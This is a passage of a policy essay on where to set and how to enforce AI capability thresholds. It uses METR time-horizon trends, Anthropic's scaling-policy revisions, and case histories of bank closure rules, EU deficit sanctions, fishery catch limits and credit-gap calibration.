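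Developers can keep the option open by publishing in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a range from hosted access, through access for selected researchers, to full publication, with developers watching how people use the model at each stage. This applies Arrow and Fisher's advice, since the developer learns as much as it can before the one irreversible step. But people who use a hosted model usually can't alter its weights, so their behaviour reveals little about what others will do once they can. Casper and colleagues therefore want testers to try removing the safeguards before release.

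### Which lessons weaken

Irreversible harm most undermines the older lesson that regulators can start with a rough threshold and correct it from experience, as Congress did with banks. That approach is reasonable only when the first failure is survivable. Relying on an insurer, as banking does, also works less well, because no fund could fully compensate the victims of a pandemic, though the threat of a large bill might still make a developer more careful.

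A grace period after a threshold is crossed makes sense for a bank, where 90 days of delay may enlarge the loss but the supervisor can still close the bank, but not for published weights. If a developer wrongly holds a model back, it can release the model later, but it can't undo wrongly publishing the weights. The rules for overrides should therefore make it harder to decide to publish than to wait, even allowing for the drawbacks of delay that Pindyck and Sunstein describe.

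The warning about favourable readings applies just as strongly. In 1989 the Canadian minister had better evidence than in any earlier year, but he still chose a quota nearly twice what his scientists suggested.

A threshold may still be too low for any test to detect, but developers can partly avoid this problem by choosing less expensive responses. Suppose the potential loss is 1,000 and experts' estimates of its probability range, as before, from 0.05 to 2 per cent. A full pause that costs 1 is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.1 per cent, and the experts disagree about whether it is. A safeguard that costs 0.2 and works half the time is worthwhile above 0.04 per cent. Every estimate is higher than that, so the developer should adopt the safeguard whichever expert is right.

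## Time to respond when capability doubles within months

Even an inexpensive safeguard helps only if it is in place in time. The C/L rule treats the response as immediate, but tests take weeks and safeguards can take months to build, and by then the developer may have a much stronger model. A threshold therefore has to allow for how much capability will grow before the response takes effect.

### How fast the indicator moves

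The best-known measure of this speed is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for METR in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

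METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the standard method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. Success rates still vary among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

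The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that has not been tested.

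A bigger uncertainty is that the pace keeps changing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the doubling time at about seven months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 to date. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported tenfold annual growth, equivalent to a doubling time of 3.6 months, but predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

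Even specialists have trouble predicting how fast AI capabilities will grow. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the leading model's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her software forecasts much too conservative because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026). METR had so few long tasks that the 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

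### Growth during a delay

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, then during a delay of t months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/3.6)

A warning line that leaves t months to respond can therefore sit no higher than the danger level divided by this factor.

| Delay | Growth | Highest warning line, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1-fold | 92% |
| 11 weeks | 1.6-fold | 61% |
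| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 31% |
| 9 months | 5.7-fold | 18% |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 10% |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks. A large safeguard project could plausibly take nine months. If a developer decided that a model with an 80-hour horizon would be dangerous and needed that long to prepare, it would have to start when models reached a horizon of about 14 hours.

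In practice the delays add up, so the growth factors for each delay multiply. Suppose the developer tests every six months, a model crosses the warning line just after a test, the next assessment takes 11 weeks, and the safeguards take nine months to build. The total delay is about 17.5 months, during which the horizon grows about 29-fold. The warning line would then have to be below three hours, which public models passed some time ago.

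The formula also smooths out jumps in growth. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. The formula predicts eight hours for the newer model, but METR's central estimate was 12. Measurement error also reduces the time to respond. If a model's true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, the developer is more than four months further along than it thinks and has lost nearly half of a nine-month buffer. The error would cancel out if it affected the danger level equally, but a developer may set that level from other evidence, such as what a skilled attacker needs to do.

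A buffer that is wide enough today may not stay wide enough. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, capability would grow 32-fold in nine months instead of 5.7-fold. This is a real possibility. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's automated-research threshold concerns progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work.

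### A longer horizon is not the same as more risk

Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the danger it poses. The tasks used to measure time horizon come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well its targets defend themselves. Risk could stay flat through several doublings and then rise sharply when models can complete the last difficult step of an attack.

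Equal multiples of the horizon don't always represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, where the leading models now are, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the finding matters more for interpreting past progress than for setting a buffer today.

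Models are also weaker at work that is hard to check. METR's staff scored evaluations designed by AI and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks within a year. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October. The ratio is rough because he derives the METR-style horizons from scores on a different index, and four months at one company is a short record. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's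 original ones.

The right growth rate to use therefore depends on the danger. Someone breaking into a computer network quickly learns whether each step has worked, much as in METR's tasks, so the fast rate is a sensible assumption for cyberattacks. It may be too fast for biology, where laboratory work gives slow and unclear feedback. But a developer that is unsure which rate applies should plan for the faster one when the harm is irreversible.

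### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in two days, much too fast for the quarterly reports and 90-day limit of the 1991 bank rule. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank's managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. Together these sums equal about two-thirds of the bank's total assets in 2021. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The latest quarter had ended on 31 December, more than nine weeks before the run.

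NTD's *Federal Reserve Admits It 'Failed' in Lead up to Silicon Valley Bank* quotes the review as attributing the speed of the run to social media and a close network of venture capital investors. A daily capital report would have given little extra warning of the run, but supervisors had seen the underlying weakness for years. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. Examiners identified problems with how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022, and the bank collapsed before they could finalise a planned downgrade. When the bank failed its own liquidity stress tests, which check whether it could pay out enough cash in a crisis, it changed its assumptions so that the risk looked smaller.

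The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervision had been "too deliberative" and that supervisors had kept gathering evidence when they should have acted. The admission is more credible because the Fed was reviewing its own conduct, though it also put part of the blame on a 2018 law and a policy of reducing the burden on banks. Once the run began, the authorities closed the bank within about a day because they already had the legal power to do so. They had prepared for that last step but had done too little about the warnings over the previous three years.

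### What became of testing intervals and buffers

Anthropic's 2023 policy made some allowance for speed. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the later changes, quotes the policy as requiring tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The policy also included tests every three months to catch improvements from further training and new tools. A reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* took the policy's safety buffer, the gap between the warning result and the real threshold, to be at least sixfold in effective compute.

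If that reading is right, a model just below the warning line at one test could grow fourfold before the next and be only a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. The buffer covered the gap between tests but left little time to build anything afterwards.

Anthropic's switch to six-monthly tests in October 2024 was reasonable at the time, because horizons were roughly doubling in six months at the pace Greenblatt calculated for that year. They now more than triple in six months. The same revision weakened one of the triggers. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own had automatically required stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's updated responsible scaling policy* objects that this ability became a "checkpoint" that calls for more evaluation and faster preparation. Bank supervisors also chose more evaluation in 2022. If the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, were not ready when a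 model needed them, the 2024 policy let Anthropic reduce the risk with interim measures until they were.

In biology, an early warning didn't settle whether the models were dangerous. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. It applied the safeguards anyway, which was the right response to an ambiguous result, but found that uncertain evidence was a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act.

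### Buying enough time

Of the possible remedies, building safeguards before they are needed transfers best from banking to AI, because it shortens the delay instead of trying to predict how much capability will grow during it. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024 and activated the safeguards in May 2025. At the present pace, capability would grow nearly fourfold in seven months. If the safeguards were already finished and the developer needed only two weeks to confirm a test result and switch them on, capability would grow about 1.1-fold, and the warning line could be set close to the danger level. OpenAI released Astra only four weeks after its warning about the model, which is rarely enough time to build a safeguard but is enough to activate a finished one.

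AI developers can also use early-warning lines, provided that crossing one starts the construction of safeguards and not just another study. The developer should add up its own delays to decide how far below the danger level to set the line, and should repeat the calculation whenever the doubling time changes. Tests also still work at a low line. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so a developer could have measured a 14-hour warning line but not an 80-hour danger level. A low line causes more false alarms, but these are tolerable if the first response takes few resources.

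Continuous monitoring is harder to copy. A bank can count withdrawals by the hour, but a time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't test every model. Developers can run quick automated tests throughout training, but Anthropic's experience in biology suggests that strong models soon pass them all. These tests are mainly useful for deciding when to begin a slower assessment.

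Bank supervisors don't decide when depositors run, but an AI developer has the advantage of deciding when to train its next model and when to release it. It can therefore require a finished assessment before either step, however long the assessment takes, much as a stock exchange stops trading to give people time to think. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* describes a partial version of this rule, with tests both during training and before release for models that had reached four times the compute of the last one tested. Such a rule holds back only the developer that follows it, and the growth formula still applies to other developers' models.

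Some safeguards can't be ready in time because nobody yet knows how to build them. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that says security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A developer that needed such security for its next model would have to delay training, because setting an earlier warning line would not make that security possible.

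## Case histories of bank, budget and fishery triggers

Early warning helps only if someone acts on it. Three older trigger regimes have run long enough, and under enough strain, to show when officials carried out the promised response and when they avoided it. They are the American bank rule of 1991, the European Union's limit on budget deficits and the catch limits in American federal fisheries. They differ in who measures the indicator, who decides whether the threshold has been crossed, what happens if nobody acts and who can override the response.

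### The bank rule on paper

Congress created the bank rule, known as prompt corrective action, in response to lenient supervision in the 1980s. *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that supervisors should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases it examined.

The rule sorts banks into five categories. Supervisors use several ratios, and a bank that fails any one of them drops to a lower category. The table shows the thresholds for the simplest ratio, capital as a share of total assets, during the financial crisis, as listed in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

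| Category | Capital ratio | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | No brokered deposits without a waiver from the deposit insurer |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The same, plus limits on executives' pay and at least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares |
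| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | A receiver or conservator within 90 days |

Brokered deposits are savings that a middleman places with banks. A weak bank can use them to grow quickly in the hope of escaping its problems, so the rule cuts them off first.

Several of the other restrictions apply automatically. A bank that falls below 4 per cent, for example, immediately loses the right to pay dividends. Closure does require the supervisor to act, but the U.S. Code makes delay difficult. An override needs the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and it expires after 90 days unless the supervisor makes a new determination and again persuades the FDIC in writing. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised in the quarter that begins 270 days after it became so, the supervisor must appoint a receiver, unless the bank meets a list of conditions, including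 positive net worth, and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

Regulators had little need to use the rule for 15 years. The number of undercapitalised banks fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. GAO attributed this partly to a strong economy.

### What happened when hundreds of banks failed

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions* counts 25 bank failures in 2008, 140 in 2009, 157 in 2010 and 92 in 2011. Supervisors followed the closure rule throughout the worst of these failures. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, found that 117 banks became critically undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010. Supervisors closed 105 of them within 90 days and the other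 12 within 129 days, using extensions allowed by law. Federal regulators told GAO that the rule also helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait.

Prompt closure did not keep the FDIC's losses low. They came to about 25 per cent of the failed banks' assets in 2006–2010, compared with about 21 per cent in 1980–1994. FDIC officials cautioned that the later figure was based on estimates that could change over the next five to ten years. Even if it was somewhat too high, losses were far above the near-zero level that many economists had expected from the rule.

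The problem was the indicator, because reported capital did not reflect what a bank's assets would fetch in an immediate sale. One quarter before failure, the typical failed bank reported capital of 1.76 per cent of its assets, compared with minus 1.03 per cent in the earlier crisis. By that measure, supervisors were closing banks sooner. But when outside advisers valued the assets of 190 failed banks for immediate sale, the median discount from book value was 36 per cent. A bank that reports $1 billion of assets and $17.6 million of capital owes $982.4 million. If its assets would fetch only $640 million, it is about $342 million short on the day the supervisor closes it. The FDIC usually lost less than this because it seldom sold everything at once, but a trigger at 2 per cent could not protect it from errors of that size.

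Graduated responses also had less time to work than Congress had assumed. The inspectors general studied 108 failed banks that had gone through the procedure and found that only 22 had triggered all three undercapitalised stages. Twenty fell straight from one of the two healthy categories to critically undercapitalised. Half of the banks that failed did so within about two quarters of first becoming undercapitalised. Examiners gave failing banks one of their two worst ratings a median of 275 days before failure, much earlier than capital fell below the minimum, which happened a median of 107 days before.

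GAO's comparison of failed banks does not show whether the procedure reduced the insurer's losses. All 270 banks that failed after going through the procedure caused losses, with a median of 27.7 per cent of assets. The median was 29.1 per cent for the 25 banks that failed without triggering it. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the procedure was associated with losses one to three percentage points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

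But the 25 banks were also subject to the rule. GAO thought they might have held more capital and relied on less stable funding, so that they could run out of cash before their capital ratios fell. The comparison also leaves out any bank that raised capital early to stay above the rule's capital thresholds, which FDIC officials said banks often did. The crisis is good evidence of how the rule worked once a bank was failing, but poor evidence of how many banks would have failed, or at what cost, if Congress had never passed it.

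### A deadline for some decisions and discretion for others

A more useful comparison is with another part of the 1991 Act. Alongside the capital rule, Congress told supervisors to write standards for how banks lend and manage themselves, so that supervisors could act against a risky bank before it lost money. The Act required the standards to include numbers. Congress dropped that requirement in 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, and supervisors were left with broad principles and wide freedom to decide when to apply them.

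Regulators seldom used the standards. Between January 2006 and March 2010, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, used them to demand plans from 21 institutions. The other agencies hardly used them, saying that their ordinary powers were quicker and worked as well. But regulators often used those powers late too. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and the third quarter of 2010, supervisors had put more than 80 per cent on a watch list, at a median of 631 days before failure. GAO found that in many cases they then took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the bank failed or its capital fell below the minimum.

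The same agencies, in the same years, met their deadlines when the law set a fixed threshold but often hesitated when it left the timing to them. This is about the closest the case histories come to an experiment, but the comparison is imperfect because closing a bank that has lost its capital is easier to justify than restraining one that is still making money, as examiners said. Numerical standards for lending might have prompted earlier action, but they would also have caught some healthy banks, and regulators expected the industry to look for loopholes.

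### IndyMac's $18 million

IndyMac, a California savings institution, avoided a supervisory response without anyone formally overriding the rule. It made more than $90 billion of mortgage loans in 2006, often without verifying borrowers' incomes. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), at times had up to 40 examiners working on it. But the OTS took no enforcement action until June 2008, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009).

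After the market for its loans collapsed in 2007, IndyMac turned to brokered deposits, which grew from about $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion the following March. To keep taking them freely, it had to remain well capitalised, which required, among other things, capital of at least 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. But its auditor, Ernst & Young, had found corrections that would have put the bank below that level on 31 March 2008.

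The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) reports that on 9 May, IndyMac's chief executive asked the OTS's regional director whether the bank could count new money from its parent company as if it had arrived by 31 March. The director agreed without asking for documents. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to meet the capital threshold.

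With a capital ratio below 10 per cent, IndyMac would have needed the FDIC's permission to take more brokered deposits. The FDIC stood to lose money if the bank failed, so it had a strong reason to examine such a request closely. Because the money was backdated, the FDIC never received a request. The FDIC told ProPublica that the OTS had notified it on 10 May of an $18 million "note receivable", a written promise of payment that could count towards the March figures. The FDIC discovered that no such note existed only after IndyMac failed.

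According to International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*, an OTS spokesman said that the transactions would have been acceptable if the banks had recorded a valid note, and that the fault amounted to "a piece of paper in a file". IndyMac's parent did have about $18.3 million in cash at the end of March, which partly supports this view, but the note was needed to show that the parent had committed the money in time. IndyMac's quarterly filing also disclosed that recent downgrades of its securities would have reduced the ratio to 9.27 per cent. The inspector general concluded that the OTS could have used this figure to move the bank to a lower category in May. The OTS moved it on 1 July and closed the bank ten days later, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $10.7 billion.

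IndyMac would very probably have failed even if the $18 million had not been backdated, and nobody can say how much the FDIC would have saved if the restriction had applied seven weeks earlier. The episode is better evidence of how a supervisor can defeat an independent check. The inspector general examined five other institutions that had backdated capital. A senior OTS official had ordered one of them to do it, and the agency made only one reverse the entry. An AI safety framework has the same weakness if it fixes the response but lets developers reinterpret their own test results.

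### The European limit on deficits

Members of the European Union agreed in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 to keep their budget deficits within 3 per cent of national output. A 1997 agreement, the Stability and Growth Pact, added a timetable and possible fines for countries that use the euro. National statistical offices measure the deficit, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks their figures. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends what to do, and the Council, made up here of national finance ministers, decides.

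The response escalated from a recommendation to a formal notice to a fine. But until 2011, no step could be taken without a large majority of the ministers' weighted votes.

In 2003 France and Germany were both running deficits of about 4 per cent of GDP. The Commission recommended that the Council find both countries' efforts insufficient and give them formal notice, the last stage before sanctions. On 25 November the ministers did not reach the majority needed to do so, and instead adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold. A country had no vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. Other ministers knew that they might need the same leniency one day.

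The Commission sued the Council in the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2004 that ministers could not suspend the procedure on terms they had set themselves. The court also held that ministers did not have to adopt the Commission's recommendations. They could therefore still halt a case lawfully by failing to agree. In 2005 governments loosened the rules, with longer deadlines and more accepted reasons for breaching the limit. Both countries had brought their deficits below 3 per cent by 2006, helped by economic growth, so the suspension did not lead to the runaway borrowing that its critics feared from those two governments. But it showed every other government that the procedure could be halted before a penalty.

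After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU reversed its voting rule on sanctions. From 2011, a fine recommended by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. This binding default faced its first serious test in 2016. Spain's deficit had been about 5 per cent of output in 2015, and Portugal's more than 4 per cent. In July 2016 the Council found that neither country had taken effective action to reduce its deficit, which started the process for a fine. The standard fine was 0.2 per cent of output, or roughly €2 billion for Spain.

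The new rules also let a country ask for leniency, and let the Commission recommend a smaller fine or none. Both countries asked, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. The Council let the recommendation stand. Under the reversed vote, a minister who wanted a fine above zero would have needed a qualified majority to get one, so the voting rule now protected the waiver.

This may have been sensible policy. Both countries had been through deep recessions, a fine would have enlarged the deficits it was meant to punish, and Portugal got below 3 per cent that same year. We can't tell from this case whether a fine would have improved either budget. But it does show that a binding default constrains only the people who vote on a proposal, since the Commission was free to propose no fine. The Council had been less forgiving about false figures, fining Spain €18.9 million in 2015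 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending.

A reform in 2024 kept the 3 per cent limit but gave each country its own spending path over several years. It also replaced the large single fine with smaller ones, of up to 0.05 per cent of output every six months, which ministers may find easier to impose. In July 2024 the Council opened procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy, but opening a procedure had usually been easier than imposing a fine.

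### Catch limits that managers may not exceed

American fishery managers often allowed more fishing than their scientists advised. Eight regional councils draw up the rules for federal waters, and people from the fishing industry hold many of the seats. In 2006 Congress amended the main fisheries law, the Magnuson–Stevens Act, to forbid any council from setting an annual catch limit above the level its scientific committee recommended. The limits had to be in place by 2010 for stocks that were being fished too hard, and by 2011 for most others. Such a law would have forbidden the Canadian minister's 1989 cod quota, which exceeded scientific advice.

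Federal scientists estimate the size of each stock. The council's scientific committee uses the estimate to set a ceiling on the catch, normally with a margin for uncertainty, and the council chooses a catch limit at or below it. Each management plan must contain "accountability measures", which set out in advance what happens if boats reach or exceed the limit. For example, the federal fisheries agency may close the season early or subtract the excess from the next year's limit. The agency has some emergency and interim powers to soften these steps, but the law gives the councils no general right to waive them. The scientific committee is only partly independent, because the council appoints it, but fishermen on a council can no longer outvote the scientists.

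Among stocks whose status the agency knew, the share being fished too intensely fell from about 17 per cent in 2007 to about 6 per cent in 2023, according to its annual reports to Congress. It is uncertain how much of this fall the catch limits caused. Some fisheries had strict limits before 2006, others gave fishermen individual shares of the catch at around the same time, and the set of stocks that scientists assess has changed. No comparable group of American fisheries stayed under the old rules.

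In the Gulf of Mexico red snapper fishery, commercial boats have individual quotas and report their landings, but the agency has to use surveys to estimate the catch of thousands of weekend anglers. The anglers went over their limit year after year. Commercial fishermen sued the agency for allowing this, and in March 2014 a federal judge ruled that the agency had failed to hold the anglers to the limit as the law required. The agency cut that year's federal season for private anglers to nine days.

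By 2017 the season was down to three days. After protests, the Commerce Department, which oversees the agency, reopened it for another 39 days. The department acknowledged that anglers would greatly exceed their limit as a result, and that the stock might take up to six years longer to recover. Conservation groups sued, and the next year the department let the Gulf states run the season under trial permits.

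The problem in the Gulf of Maine cod fishery was different. Fishermen mostly stayed within the limits, but a 2008 assessment had overestimated the stock, and the water was warming. By 2014 scientists put the spawning stock at 3 to 4 per cent of its target. People can obey a limit and still do damage if the estimate behind it is wrong. Banks that failed soon after reporting healthy capital had much the same problem.

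### Why some defaults held

The bank closures had a deadline that applied unless two agencies agreed to extend it, and the fishery closures followed from plans already in force. The European procedure in 2003 needed a majority of ministers to vote for an unpleasant measure. This need for a further decision is the clearest difference between the defaults that held and those that officials waived, and the neglected lending standards in the 1991 Act fit this pattern.

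Reversing the default still did not prevent leniency in 2016. People who wanted leniency looked for whatever step the rule had left open. The OTS changed the date of a payment, the Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the Commerce Department reopened a season. Only the Commerce Department openly allowed a breach of the limit, and it was soon in court. The other two formally followed their procedures, or appeared to, which made their decisions harder to challenge. A rule that makes overrides difficult therefore also has to protect the measurement and the recommendation, or people who want leniency will use those steps instead.

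The harm a rule would do if enforced also affected whether it was followed. When a small bank closes, another bank usually takes over its deposits and most customers notice little. When some of the largest banks were close to failing in 2008, regulators used emergency powers to assist them because they expected the failures to damage confidence in the whole system. A catch limit usually takes away part of a fleet's season. Officials set aside the red snapper default when the season had shrunk to three days, and the European default when the penalty would have fallen on governments already short of money.

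It also helped if an outsider could make officials follow the rule. Commercial fishermen had a direct interest in stopping the anglers' excess catch and could go to court over it. The Commission could also sue the Council, but no judge could make ministers vote for a sanction. In banking, the inspector general's compulsory review came too late for IndyMac, but it exposed the backdating, and Congress later abolished the OTS.

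Three regimes are too few to separate these explanations. The process for closing a small American bank had nearly every feature that might help: a fixed deadline, a second agency with money at stake, a routine procedure and an investigation afterwards. We cannot tell from these cases which features a new regime could do without.

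## Statistical calibration and the shortage of AI episodes

Officials can act every time an indicator crosses its line and still fail because the line is in the wrong place. American supervisors closed banks on schedule, but a line at 2 per cent was too low to protect the insurer. With enough past episodes, analysts can test where a line belongs. They pick a position and count the crises it would have caught, the crises it would have missed and the false alarms, when the indicator crossed the line but no crisis followed. Then they move the line and count again. A more sensitive line catches more crises but raises more false alarms, so someone still has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

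### The credit-to-GDP gap

The best-documented example concerns how much extra capital banks should hold during a lending boom. The indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is lending to households and firms as a percentage of national output, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. If lending is 125 per cent of output and the trend is 122, the gap is 3 points. A large gap suggests that borrowing has grown faster than the economy can support.

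Borio and Lowe (2002) tested the idea in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, using data from 34 countries where 38 banking crises began between 1970 and 1999. They calculated each year's trend without later data, because a supervisor at the time would not have had them. A threshold about 4 points above trend identified 79 per cent of the crises at a one-year horizon and gave false alarms about 18 per cent of the time. Also requiring share prices to be at least 40 per cent above trend cut false alarms to below 5 per cent, but the combined rule identified only 42 per cent of the crises. Some of the correct signals came in the year of the crisis itself, too late for banks to raise capital.

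*Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) repeated the exercise with quarterly data from 36 countries. The data covered 49 crises, 36 of which could be used for this indicator. An alarm counted as correct if a crisis began within three years.

| Line, in points above trend | Crises caught | False alarms, as a share of quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% |
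| 4 | 83% | 29% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% |
| 10 | 67% | 11% |
| 14 | 42% | 5% |

Crises in the sample came every 20 to 25 years on average, so a typical country might have four in a century. A line at 10 points would catch two or three of them and give false alarms in about nine other years. A line at 2 points would catch three or four, with about 30 years of false alarms. The lower line therefore adds roughly 25 years of false alarms for each extra crisis it catches, and is worth having only if a missed crisis does more than 25 times as much harm as a year of needless precaution. This calculation applies the C/L rule using counts instead of invented probabilities.

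Different officials may weigh the two errors differently. Borio and Lowe thought that a central bank would face heavy criticism if it raised interest rates to counter a danger that turned out not to exist, but that bank supervisors could perhaps tolerate more false alarms.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, avoided choosing a single line. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) starts the extra capital at a gap of 2 points and raises it steadily to a maximum at 10:

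extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points calls for 1.25 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Banks get up to a year to raise the money, so the Committee wanted the gap to cross the lower line two or three years before a crisis. In Britain it would have done so in the third quarter of 2004, exactly three years before the crisis there. In Germany the guide would have failed completely, because the danger came from German banks' exposures abroad. Lending there was about 11 points below trend in the year before the 2007 crisis.

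The Committee did not make the formula binding. It told national authorities to use judgement and said the guide "does not need to play a dominant role". Drehmann and colleagues also concluded that some discretion was inevitable, because every indicator they tested gave false signals.

Critics have focused on the trend. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US gap as it would have been calculated at the time with the gap calculated from later data. The revisions were as large as the gap itself, mainly because later years changed the estimate of the trend. In late 2001 and again in mid-2003, the rule would have required extra capital based on the early figures but not the final ones. Acting on the early figures could have cut lending substantially just after a recession. This is a strong objection to relying on the gap in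 any one country, but a weaker objection to the counts in the table, which also used only the trend as estimated at each date and so already include many errors of this kind.

Other researchers dispute the settings. *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* (Kauko and Tölö, 2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the trend should follow the data much more closely than the Basel formula allows. *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Wezel, 2019) argues that in EU countries the gap is not always the best guide to the loan losses the capital has to cover.

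The sample is also smaller than it looks, because nine of the 24 crises in the Basel Committee's table began in 2007 or 2008 as parts of one global crisis, though Kauko and Tölö found that 2008 did not dominate their longer record. The Committee also tested its thresholds on the same crises it had used to choose them, which makes any rule look better than it is. The preferred threshold moved from about 4 points in 2002 to 10 in 2011, partly because the two studies defined the best threshold differently. Dozens of crises were enough to show that the gap is useful, but not to establish one threshold that everyone would accept.

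### Trading halts, adjusted one episode at a time

Stock exchanges have had far fewer emergencies to learn from. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 per cent, and the next day trading in many shares stopped because there were no buyers. In 1988 the exchanges replaced these improvised halts with a rule that trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (then about 12 per cent) and for two hours if it fell 400 (about 20 per cent).

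The exchanges later raised the thresholds, but share prices rose faster. On 27 October 1997 a 350-point fall in the Dow, by then only 4.5 per cent, stopped trading for half an hour. Prices reached the next threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed early. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), which brought together the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators, concluded that the market had been working well and had not needed a halt. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The group's staff also suspected that fear of the second halt had made people sell faster. The exchanges moved the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

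In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent, not enough to reach the new first line, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), published by a stock exchange, reports a consensus that a halt would have been better. The exchanges lowered the lines to 7, 13 and 20 per cent and switched to the broader S&P 500 index. The lines had earlier been raised because of one needless halt. Both the increase and the reduction may have been sensible, but each relied heavily on a single bad day.

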